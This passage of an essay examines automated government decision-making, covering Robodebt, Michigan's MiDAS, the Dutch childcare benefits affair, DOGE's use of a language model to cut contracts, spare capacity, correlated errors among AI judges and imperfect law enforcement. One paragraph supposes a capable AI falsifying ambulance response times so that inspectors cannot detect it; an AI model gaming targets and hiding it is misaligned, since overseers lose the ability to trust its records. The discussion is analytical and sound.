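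These findings are compatible with those of Propper and colleagues, whose main measure of quality was the death rate, which does not change when a patient goes blind waiting for a follow-up appointment. Bevan and Hood also looked at different services, and they could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine because nobody had systematically audited the figures. For planned operations, most of it seems to have been genuine. Targets led hospitals to treat many people sooner, but they also led some hospitals to falsify records or neglect patients whom the targets did not cover.

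### Robodebt

English hospital managers still dealt with doctors and patients in person, but Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid benefits with as little human involvement as possible. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, later investigated how the scheme came about. Tasmanian Times reproduced its findings in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

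Australian benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only the employer's total for a longer period, often a whole year. For years, officials had compared benefit and tax records and picked out about 20,000 suspicious files annually for a compliance officer to examine. The new scheme targeted 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. The system prompted people to explain the difference online. If they didn't, it divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their actual income.

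Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman claims it for 13 fortnights while she has no work, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 and claims nothing. She has followed the rules and owes nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the system averages over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. It then calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight while she was out of work and was overpaid by A$450. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, and a 10% penalty brings it to A$6,435. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits don't have them.

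By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Australian Senate committee report, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and the next year it decided to cancel the debts based on it. It paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2026. Robodebt was the largest part of a package of measures that was originally supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

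Automation made the error much bigger but did not cause it. A clerk with a calculator would also have got A$5,850, but would probably have telephoned the claimant or her employer as well. The designers removed that step to save money, and left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Only about 40% of people had made contact in pilots in 2015, so officials could have predicted that the system would use averaging on most of the rest. The software also had its own faults, such as counting the same job twice when an employer's name was written in two ways.

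The law was sound, because it required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers pointed out this requirement in 2014, before the scheme began, and a briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes. Within weeks, officials had written a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was required and that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commission called the claim about the method false. It blamed public servants' eagerness to please ministers who wanted savings, and years of hostile talk about people on welfare by politicians of both main parties, although there was very little fraud.

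### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with harsher penalties. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for conflicts between claimants' records and their employers'. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so somebody accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

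The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. An initial check found that 93% of 22,427 automatic findings were wrong. A fuller review found that 85% of 40,195 automatic findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 that involved staff, which makes about 44,000 false accusations in total. The comparison suggests that human involvement helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of case. It also shows that involving a person is a poor safeguard if that person mostly accepts what the computer proposes.

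Automation was more to blame in Michigan than in Australia, because fraud requires intent, and the system inferred intent from a mismatch or an unanswered questionnaire. But the state's legislators had set the severe penalties, and its managers had decided that failing to answer could count as proof. The agency also had a financial reason not to check fraud findings closely, since the fund that received the penalties grew from a few million dollars to more than $150 million. Michigan refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

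### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a machine-learning system selected childcare benefit claims for checking, but human officials made most of the decisions that ruined people. The tax authority paid the benefits in advance and verified the claims later. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

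The treatment of families after they came under suspicion did even more damage. Parents might, for example, have paid €12,000 for childcare and received €10,000 in benefit, but have receipts for only €11,500. A proportionate rule would take back about €417. The tax authority would instead demand the whole €10,000, because it interpreted the law as denying any benefit to parents who couldn't prove all their costs. Officials often refused affordable repayment plans to those they labelled fraudulent. Many families went into debt, and some lost their homes.

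The highest administrative court had accepted this interpretation for years, until October 2019. Politicians had demanded tougher checks after a 2013 scandal over benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, and the tax authority expected its anti-fraud work to pay for itself. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

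A fairer risk model would have spared many families of foreign origin from being singled out, which matters in itself. But the same rule would have been just as cruel to families chosen at random. Of the three cases, this one involved the most sophisticated computer system, but it is the hardest to blame on a computer.

### Cutting government with AI

In 2025 the United States government used AI to decide what it should stop doing. President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office, and Elon Musk was its most prominent figure. One of its engineers wrote a program for the Department of Veterans Affairs that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them.

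The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code, which saved effort by giving the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or roughly 1,600 words. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. It had to judge whether the department's own staff could take over the work but had no information about who those staff were or what they already did. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Officials said people reviewed the list before cancelling anything, and the engineer agreed nobody should simply have followed his code. By June 2025, the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

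The Washington Post reported in July 2025 on a DOGE plan to use another AI tool to eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations. Half of them may have been unnecessary, but nobody could have known this before reading them. An AI that must find 100,000 rules to abolish will rank them all and go down the list until it has enough, however useful the last few thousand are.

DOGE's savings are hard to measure because it often counted the maximum value of a cancelled contract as a saving. If an agency could spend up to $10 million under a contract but expected to spend only $2 million, cancelling it saves $2 million at most. Politico examined $32.7 billion of claimed contract savings in August 2025 and estimated the real figure was closer to $1.4 billion. Politico's estimate covered DOGE's cancellations in general, so it doesn't show whether the contracts an AI picked were better or worse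 choices than the rest.

### Automation that helped

Some of the same techniques work well when governments use them to give people benefits. American states compare lists of families who receive food assistance with school enrolment records, and children who appear on both get free school meals without applying. Australia used the same kind of data-matching, but mistakes do much less harm here. If the system misses a child, her parents can still fill in the ordinary form, and if it includes one by mistake, the government pays for some extra lunches. The matching makes the programme more generous, and also more efficient, because families have less paperwork and schools have fewer forms to process.

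Togo used machine learning with a similar aim during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government wanted to send cash to poor people in rural areas but had no reliable register of them. Researchers trained a model to estimate poverty from patterns of mobile phone use, and the government sent payments to people's phones. In tests, the model missed 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the available alternatives, which selected whole districts or occupations. A complete register would have done better, but Togo could not have built one in time. The method could not find people without phones, and it depended on phone records that many people would consider private.

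### Would better AI have prevented the failures?

A modern AI system would avoid many of the technical mistakes in these cases. It could read a whole contract, notice that two employers' names referred to the same firm, and recognise from the legislation that averaging was unlawful. Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, so its failure is not evidence that current AI would decide claims badly. These cases also don't show how often automation fails, because governments hold inquiries into disasters but rarely into systems that work.

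More intelligence would have made less difference to the decisions around the technology. Australian lawyers had explained the problem with averaging before the first letter went out. An honest AI system might have refused to draft the false statement to Cabinet, or given ministers the legal advice directly, and either could have stopped the scheme. But the officials who controlled the system would have had to allow this, and they were under pressure to find savings.

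A more accurate system can still make more mistakes if a government uses it to check far more people. Suppose compliance officers investigate 20,000 people a year and wrongly accuse 5% of them, or 1,000 people. Suppose an AI system sends 20,000 notices a week, or about a million a year, and only 0.5% are wrong. It would accuse 5,200 innocent people a year. It would also find many more real overpayments, and a government might reasonably think that worthwhile if innocent people could clear their names quickly. In Australia and Michigan, though, innocent people first had to find out that they had been accused, and then find evidence that the government had not bothered to collect.

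A more capable system might also be better at gaming its targets. Inspectors caught the English ambulance services because the false response times formed a spike at the eight-minute target. An AI that managed both the ambulances and their records could falsify the times without leaving a spike. To detect this, inspectors would need a separate record of when each ambulance arrived.

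## What is lost when spare capacity is removed?

On most days, a second record of ambulance arrivals would match the first and give inspectors no new information, so an optimiser that had to cut costs would probably drop it. Idle caseworkers and empty hospital beds also look wasteful, because they cost money every month but are useful only when demand jumps or something breaks.

### Queues

Suppose one caseworker in the benefits office handles urgent claims and can decide 10 an hour on average. If 8 arrive each hour, the caseworker has nothing to do for a fifth of the day, and a manager might reasonably want to fill that time. The simplest model of a queue shows what would happen. It assumes that one person serves the queue, and that both the arrivals and the time each claim takes are random (technically, Poisson arrivals and exponential service times). The average time from a claim's arrival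 to its decision is then

1/(capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are per hour. If the caseworker costs £40 an hour, the results are:

| Load | Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Staff cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 30 minutes | £5.00 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2 hours | £4.21 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10 hours | £4.04 |

Raising the caseworker's load from 80% to 99% saves 96p a claim and makes the average claimant wait nine and a half hours longer. The caseworker can't use a quiet hour on Monday to decide claims that will arrive on Tuesday. So with almost no spare time, the backlog from one busy spell is still there when the next one starts.

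A sudden shock is worse. If a factory closes and 100 extra claims arrive at once, a caseworker who can handle 10 claims an hour and is at 80% load has room for 2 of them an hour, and clears the backlog in 50 working hours. At 99% load, the caseworker has room for only a tenth of a claim an hour, so clearing the backlog takes 1,000 working hours, or about six months.

There are other ways to shorten a queue. If ten caseworkers shared one queue at 99% load, the average time per claim would be about one hour instead of ten, because a slow claim would hold up only one caseworker. An AI system could spread out arrivals by offering appointments. It could also decide claims itself, and extra computing capacity is much cheaper than extra staff.

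Hospitals have fewer of these options, because they can't schedule emergencies and nurses take years to train. In 1999 Adrian Bagust, Michael Place and John Posnett simulated emergency admissions to a hospital and found a noticeable risk of running out of beds once average occupancy passed about 85%. At 90% or more, the hospital could expect regular shortages. A large hospital can safely run fuller, for the same reason that ten caseworkers can, so 85% is not a limit for every hospital, although people sometimes quote it as one.

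### Duplication

Duplicate checks are another kind of slack. The political scientist Martin Landau defended them in a 1969 article, when reformers of American government wanted agencies that never overlapped. He started from the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system with enough redundancy can be more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's article at length.

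Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, and a check on refusals misses 10% of the errors. One check leaves 100 wrong refusals, two leave 10 and three leave 1. The third check costs about as much as the first, but every check divides the remaining errors by ten.

Landau also argued that an organisation with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the American military, which paid an average of over $400 million per rocket launch. The military learned how expensive that was only when another company, SpaceX, offered launches to low orbit for under $100 million. If one AI system ran every benefits office the same way, nobody would have a different office to learn from.

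*The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) applies the argument to NASA. During the Apollo programme, NASA paid for rival designs and independent tests, and had a separate unit review every decision to launch. For the space shuttle, it put cost first, reduced testing and cut parallel development. In 1986, rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing seven people. Landau and Chisholm claim that the change of priorities virtually guaranteed the disaster. That seems too strong, since they also describe a fire that killed three astronauts during the more cautious Apollo programme. The joint that failed on Challenger also had a backup seal, but the cold stiffened both seals.

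### Checks that fail together

The calculation that three checks leave only one error assumes that they fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) shows how often engineers have wrongly assumed this. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two identical guidance computers. One produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down, and the other did the same a few milliseconds later. Engineers try to avoid this by building the backup to a different design. According to Downer, experiments suggest that this makes systems safer, but not as safe as they would be if the designs failed independently.

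If all three checks in the benefits office run on the same AI model, they may misread the same claims, and up to 100 errors will remain. Models from different companies should do better, but there is evidence that they also tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. For comparison, 100 people had labelled each pair. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

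k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. The three most similar pairs of models each came from two different companies.

Checks in a benefits office might be more or less alike than Kohli's judges. If their failures were equally correlated, two checks would miss about 45 of the 1,000 wrong refusals, rather than the 10 expected if they failed independently. The figure for three checks depends on how the failures cluster, but a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) gives about 27 rather than 1. That is still a useful improvement on the 100 that a single check would miss, but a minister who multiplied the error rates would underestimate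 the remaining wrong refusals by a factor of about 27.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some events would have surprised any forecaster. The 32 AI advisers that the UAE's Cabinet approved would provide far fewer than 32 independent opinions if they all ran on similar models.

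Some of this similarity may come from the questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, or even reversed, once they accounted for question difficulty. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models can look like a hard question. When they compared OpenAI's models only with each other, the similarity seemed to vanish, though these models are probably closely related. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained at most 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions.

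If three checks all miss a wrong refusal, the claimant goes without money, but the remedy depends on why the checks missed it. Adding a human checker would help a great deal if only AI models find the claim hard, but little if people find it hard too.

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even when it looks like the best choice for each organisation using it. One organisation's mistake matters less if another is likely to decide differently.

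Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is unfair. But applicants whom the models misjudge have little chance of a different decision elsewhere, and the same is true of claimants whose appeals go to a similar model. The asylum seekers in Miami, where judges differed widely, at least had a chance of getting a lenient one.

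### Tuned to the last fire

Spruce failed in Germany partly because foresters had no data on the soil. Even with accurate data, an optimiser can create a system that is likely to fail if conditions change.

In a hypothetical 100-acre forest, any fire burns the whole block in which it starts. The forester can afford firebreaks for 12 blocks and knows that nine in ten fires start in the eastern half. The best plan is nine small blocks in the east and three large ones in the west, which loses 6.7 acres in an average fire, compared with 8.3 for six equal blocks on each side. Then a new road opens, and nine in ten fires start in the west. The optimised forest now loses 15.6 acres per fire on average, while the evenly divided one would still lose 8.3.

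Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, from the late 1990s, studies a more detailed version of this model. The forest is a 32-by-32 grid, and a computer adds trees one at a time wherever each would most increase the number expected to survive a fire. The result was a dense forest with carefully placed firebreaks and yields above 90% of the maximum. For a given number of trees, its fires were much smaller than those in a randomly planted forest. But one tree in the wrong place could let a fire through a break, and a change in where sparks fell could make large fires more common than small ones. The title is their name for this combination of robustness to expected shocks and extreme sensitivity to unexpected ones. They think power grids and computer networks have it too, though they warn that their model is at best remotely connected with real forestry.

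Governments can make the same mistake when people do the planning. In 2024 the official inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19 concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were mainly for influenza.

### Too much slack

More slack is not always better, however. In 1996 the management scholars Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati published a survey of 264 departments in two multinational companies. To measure slack, they asked managers how badly output would suffer if their department lost 10% of its staff time or its budget. Departments with a moderate amount of slack reported the most innovation. Nohria and Gulati argued that people with no slack can't risk experiments that may fail, while people with a lot of it keep bad projects going. Because the managers reported on their own departments, and the companies were not governments, we can't use the survey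 to work out how many spare caseworkers a benefits office should employ, but it does suggest that the best number is neither zero nor very large.

Backups can also cause harm directly. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Similarly, a benefits office that requires three approvals before each payment will catch more fraud, but each approval is another chance to refuse an honest claimant.

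### Skills as a reserve

Experienced staff are also a reserve, because they can take over when the software fails. This reserve is unusually easy to lose by accident. Rohde's *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes two stages of this loss. In "masking", plausible AI output convinces managers that the organisation no longer needs its staff's abilities. In "erosion", it hires fewer beginners and experienced people leave, until nobody is left who understands why the system works as it does.

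Rohde argues from other people's research and does not measure any loss of skill. His paper's best evidence for masking is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. AI has since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason not to judge a tool by how productive its users feel.

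In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published more direct evidence that skills erode. They studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI during colonoscopies to spot adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

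AI may also stop people from acquiring a skill. In a randomised experiment published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The experiment found slower learning in a single short session, but it did not test what happens over a career.

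Some lost skills don't matter: few sailors can navigate by the stars, and they rarely need to. But the benefits office would still need people who could decide urgent claims if the AI were out of action for a month. A caseworker who only supervises an accurate system gets little practice, and Downer notes that watching for very rare failures demands an unrealistic tolerance for boredom. Airlines send pilots to simulators to keep them in practice. The office could have its staff decide a tenth of all claims without the AI.

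### Would a good optimiser keep a reserve?

A supporter of AI government can reply that these are all examples of bad optimisation. If delay is costly, its cost belongs in the objective. In the queue model, the cheapest level of capacity is then

arrivals + √(h × arrivals/c)

where h is the cost of keeping one claimant waiting for an hour and c is the hourly cost of being able to decide one more claim an hour. The caseworker costs £40 an hour and can decide 10 claims, so c is £4. With 8 arrivals an hour and a waiting cost of £1, the best capacity is 9.4 claims an hour, which is a load of 85%. If waiting costs £10, the best load is 64%, so a good optimiser would keep even more slack than the manager wanted to eliminate.

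The reply also works for the forest. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) changed the objective to penalise very large fires more than in proportion to their size. This eliminated the risk of losing the whole forest and lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to between 0.888 and 0.900, depending on how cautious the forester was. They expected the cautious design to cope better with gaps in the firebreaks and changes in where sparks fell, but did not test this. They also warn that caution could reduce yield more in other models. Even Landau and Chisholm accept that there is a best amount to spend on reliability, though they think most organisations spend too little.

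Electricity grids show that this can work in practice. Operators commonly keep enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of their largest source of power. They know how large that source is and have long records of how often generators fail. Regulators and customers also hold them responsible for blackouts. Better forecasts from AI could let them keep less reserve with the same safety.

Protection against a rare disaster is much harder to price. Suppose a reserve costs £1 million a year and would prevent a loss of £50 million. It is worth keeping if the chance of disaster is above 2% a year. If a pump has failed several times in a thousand machine-years, engineers can use the records to tell whether its risk of failure is above such a threshold. But a century of history contains too few pandemics to show whether the chance of a bad one is 1% a year or 3%, and the next one may be unlike any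 of them. An AI system could give a precise estimate, but the decision to keep or scrap the reserve would depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data.

Even when everybody knows the odds, the person who decides may not care about the whole period. If the chance of disaster is 5% a year, scrapping the reserve saves £5 million over five years and adds an expected loss of £12.5 million. But there is a 77% chance that no disaster happens in those five years, so a minister who then leaves office will probably look prudent.

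In 2006 California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and a stockpile of about 50 million masks. In 2011, facing a huge budget deficit, the state stopped paying the $5.8 million a year needed to maintain them, according to a 2020 investigation by the Los Angeles Times and the news organisation Reveal. The masks would have needed replacing before COVID-19 arrived, so keeping the stockpile ready would have meant paying for it every year for years while nobody used it.

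An AI system doesn't have to win elections, so it could in principle protect a reserve for fifty years, but only if its objective counted losses that far ahead. Ministers set that objective, and they still have electoral reasons to leave those losses out. A law requiring the benefits office to keep a tenth of its staff time free is cruder, because a tenth may be the wrong amount, but it lets the office prepare for a shock without having to predict it first.

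## Does tolerance depend on imperfect enforcement?

A shortage of staff sometimes protects people. A benefits office with three inspectors has to ignore most small breaches of its rules, so a claimant who earns £10 from selling eggs and forgets to report it will probably hear nothing. If the rules stayed the same but an AI system could check every claimant's bank account each night at almost no cost, she would hear about it the next morning.

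Many laws are easy to live under only because officials apply them unevenly and with some judgement. Some critics of automation therefore think a free society needs imperfect enforcement, which an optimiser would treat as a fault to correct. Supporters of automation reply that officials overlook some people's breaches much more readily than others'.

### From the counter to the code

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied officials who deal with the public directly, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have more cases than they have time for, their instructions conflict, and their supervisors rarely see them at work. They cope by developing routines for deciding who gets attention, and Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy the public receives. He thought the routines could be unkind, because overworked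 officials stereotype people and prefer the cases most likely to turn out well.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis's 2002 article *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* describes how software reduced this discretion in Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. At first officials decided cases themselves. Later they filled in screens that limited their choices, and eventually the computer decided nearly everything. A roadside camera photographed a number plate, and the system found the owner and sent the fine.

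Discretion had moved to the people who designed the system. A programmer who decides how the software should treat a student's irregular income settles thousands of cases at once, without meeting any of the students. Bovens and Zouridis worried that parliaments and courts were not set up to supervise such choices. Robodebt's designers made a choice of this kind when they removed the step of telephoning the claimant.

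### A tax system without gaps

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality and uses an AI system to find the most effective taxes for doing so. The AI Economist taxed simulated agents, but this system would experiment on real taxpayers, observe their responses and keep revising the rates and exemptions. They assume that the system works to see which objections would remain.

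One concern is that the system would pursue equality at the expense of other values, such as people's control over their own money. Another is that it would shape the preferences of the citizens who are supposed to choose its goal. The paper also points out that chance and officials' discretion have always "cushioned" the effect of laws on people. If the state pursued every policy as efficiently as possible, we might find that we had never been comfortable with the policies themselves.

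Making the AI fair and transparent would not restore the leniency that imperfect enforcement allowed. Suppose the tax office must fine anyone who files a day late £100. Auditors can check that the system fines rich and poor alike, and the government can publish the code. But a widow who missed the deadline because of a funeral still has to pay, and she is less likely to escape the fine than when a clerk handled her case. Audits are good at finding systems that don't work as their designers intended, but this system is working as intended.

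Mökander and Schroeder's discussion of Sweden suggests that people can do without much of the cushion, though they do not measure how much it matters. Most Swedes file their taxes with a click on their phone, and the system has few special deductions. They cite research by Sven Steinmo and John D'Attoma, who found that people tend to trust institutions and obey laws more where the rules are clear and consistently applied. Americans resent their taxes partly because they suspect that others are getting a better deal.

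Depending on an official's kindness also has a disadvantage. The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that automated decisions make people freer, because nobody has to please an official. Mökander and Schroeder agree that this is a reason to support automation, just as it is a reason to support the rule of law.

### Five hundred speeding tickets

A speed limit looks like the easiest kind of law to automate, since a car is either above it or not. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in 2013 by asking 52 programmers to write software that would issue mock tickets for an hour-long commute. The programmers, computer science students at the American military academy West Point, had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They received the speeds the car's computer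 had recorded and the limits along the route. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programmers' software issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. At the top of this range, the driver would have received more than 500 tickets for a single trip, on a route where there were never more than two police cars. The programmers had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds, and what to do about hills, which pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control correctly. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their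 own software, all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in an exemption for herself.

Some of this spread arose because the groups had different instructions and the students had no legal training. But *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which legally trained people also produced different versions when they turned parts of the Australian Copyright Act into code, unless they had first agreed on what the key terms meant. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes the same problem in Italy's electoral law, where programmers who interpret the text separately can get different election results from the same votes.

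A modern AI system would recognise that 500 tickets for one commute is absurd. It would still have to choose how far over the speed limit to let drivers go, perhaps five miles an hour or ten. A police officer makes that choice for one road on one afternoon, but the system would make it for the whole country.

### Keeping enforcement inefficient

The same researchers later proposed a remedy in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti et al., 2015). They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, which roughly means detecting a breach, deciding whether somebody is guilty and punishing them. They argue that a government that automates one of these should deliberately preserve human judgement and delay in the others. In Modesto, California, for example, cameras photographed cars running red lights, but a police officer reviewed each case and rejected about 20%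 of them. Iowa City went further and banned automated traffic tickets unless an officer at the scene saw the offence and issued the ticket there.

Their main reason is that legislators set penalties assuming that enforcement would be expensive. If the police catch one speeding driver in a hundred, a £100 fine costs drivers an average of £1 per offence. If cameras catch everybody, the average rises to £100, even though no legislature voted for the increase.

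Hartzog and colleagues do not say how to measure inefficiency, so it is hard to tell when a government has preserved enough of it. Delay can also hurt the innocent, who may wait months for an appeal. The officer in Modesto was useful because he looked carefully at the photographs, and working more slowly would not have made him more useful. A human reviewer may also accept most of what the computer proposes, as the staff who handled Michigan's fraud findings did.

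An economist might suggest the simpler remedy of catching everyone and cutting the fine. Fresno, California, tested something close to this on lawn watering in 2018. Its rules allowed outdoor watering on only three nights a week in summer. About 68% of households had broken them at least once in the summer of 2016, but five part-time inspectors had punished only 0.4% of violations. For *Man vs. Machine* (2023), Browne, Gazze and colleagues worked with the city to assign households at random to these inspectors or to automatic enforcement by smart water meters, which detected every hour of heavy use at a forbidden time. They also cut the fines for some households to a quarter or half of the usual amount.

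Over three months, automation raised the share of households fined from 0.1% to about 14%. Violations fell by 17% and water use by 3%, which helps in a drought. But complaints and disputes rose by 1,102%. The city suspended the fines, weakened the rules and then adopted new ones that in effect outlawed automatic enforcement. Lower fines did not reduce the complaints. People may have objected more to being caught than to the size of the fine, but the fines appeared only on the following month's water bill, so some households may not have noticed how large they were.

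*Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, a commentary on the Fresno experiment, calls strict laws with little enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". Activists get the law they want, and moderate voters, who outnumber them, can mostly ignore it. On this account, the inspectors in Fresno were part of a political compromise, and the smart meters disrupted that compromise.

### Breaking a law to change it

Imperfect enforcement may also help societies discover which laws are mistaken. Hartzog and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that social change sometimes requires people to break the law. If a mistaken ban is imperfectly enforced, some people will break it and their neighbours will see that little harm follows. Voters then have evidence for repeal that nobody could have collected under perfect enforcement.

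Connecticut's ban on contraception is a good test of this argument. An 1879 law made it a crime even for married couples to use contraceptives. By the middle of the twentieth century, drugstores in the state sold them openly and prosecutors almost never brought a case. Many people had broken the law without any obvious harm, as the argument requires. Yet the legislature repeatedly rejected bills to repeal it from the 1920s onwards. The law did not trouble married couples with a private doctor, so they had little reason to fight it. Poorer women had more reason, because the threat of prosecution had kept the state's birth control clinics closed since 1940.

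In 1961 the United States Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, largely because the state was not enforcing it. That November Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood League, and Lee Buxton, a doctor, opened a clinic in New Haven in order to be arrested. A court fined them $100 each, which gave them a conviction to appeal, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban for married couples. Justice William Douglas used the prospect of full enforcement as an argument against the law, asking whether anyone would allow the police to search marital bedrooms for signs of contraceptives.

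The Connecticut case supports only half of the argument. Years of lawbreaking had made the ban look pointless, but lax enforcement also helped it survive, and it fell only after two people forced the state to act. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no method of getting bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". Fresno's experience seems to support this, since residents got their rules changed soon after the meters began to enforce them.

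But that method depends on who gets caught. In Fresno the wealthy and the heaviest water users complained most often, and the city listened. People with less influence, such as benefit claimants, might live under a perfectly enforced bad rule for decades. Perfect prevention would be worse. Griswold could break the law openly and accept the penalty, but if software had kept the clinic's door locked, she could not have committed the offence that led to her appeal.

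### Who gets the leniency

The strongest evidence against relying on officials' discretion comes from speeding tickets in Florida, where police officers often reduce a driver's fine by writing down a lower speed than they saw. Nearly a third of the state's speeding tickets are for exactly nine miles an hour over the limit, just below the point where the fine rises by $75, and fewer than 1% are for eight or ten. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), the economists Felipe Gonçalves and Steven Mello found that officers of the Florida Highway Patrol gave this discount to minority drivers less often than to white ones. They estimated that 42% of the officers discriminated.

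Ticket records include only the drivers whom officers chose to stop, and groups may drive differently. A 2025 study in *Science* by Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues largely overcame this problem by using location data from Lyft, a ride-hailing company, to measure how fast its drivers in Florida were going. At the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket, and they paid 23 to 34% more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offences did not explain the gap.

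The pattern extends beyond Florida and beyond speeding. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2020) examined nearly 100 million traffic stops across the United States and found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers find it harder to see a driver's race. They also concluded, by comparing how often officers searched each group with how often they found drugs or weapons, that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers.

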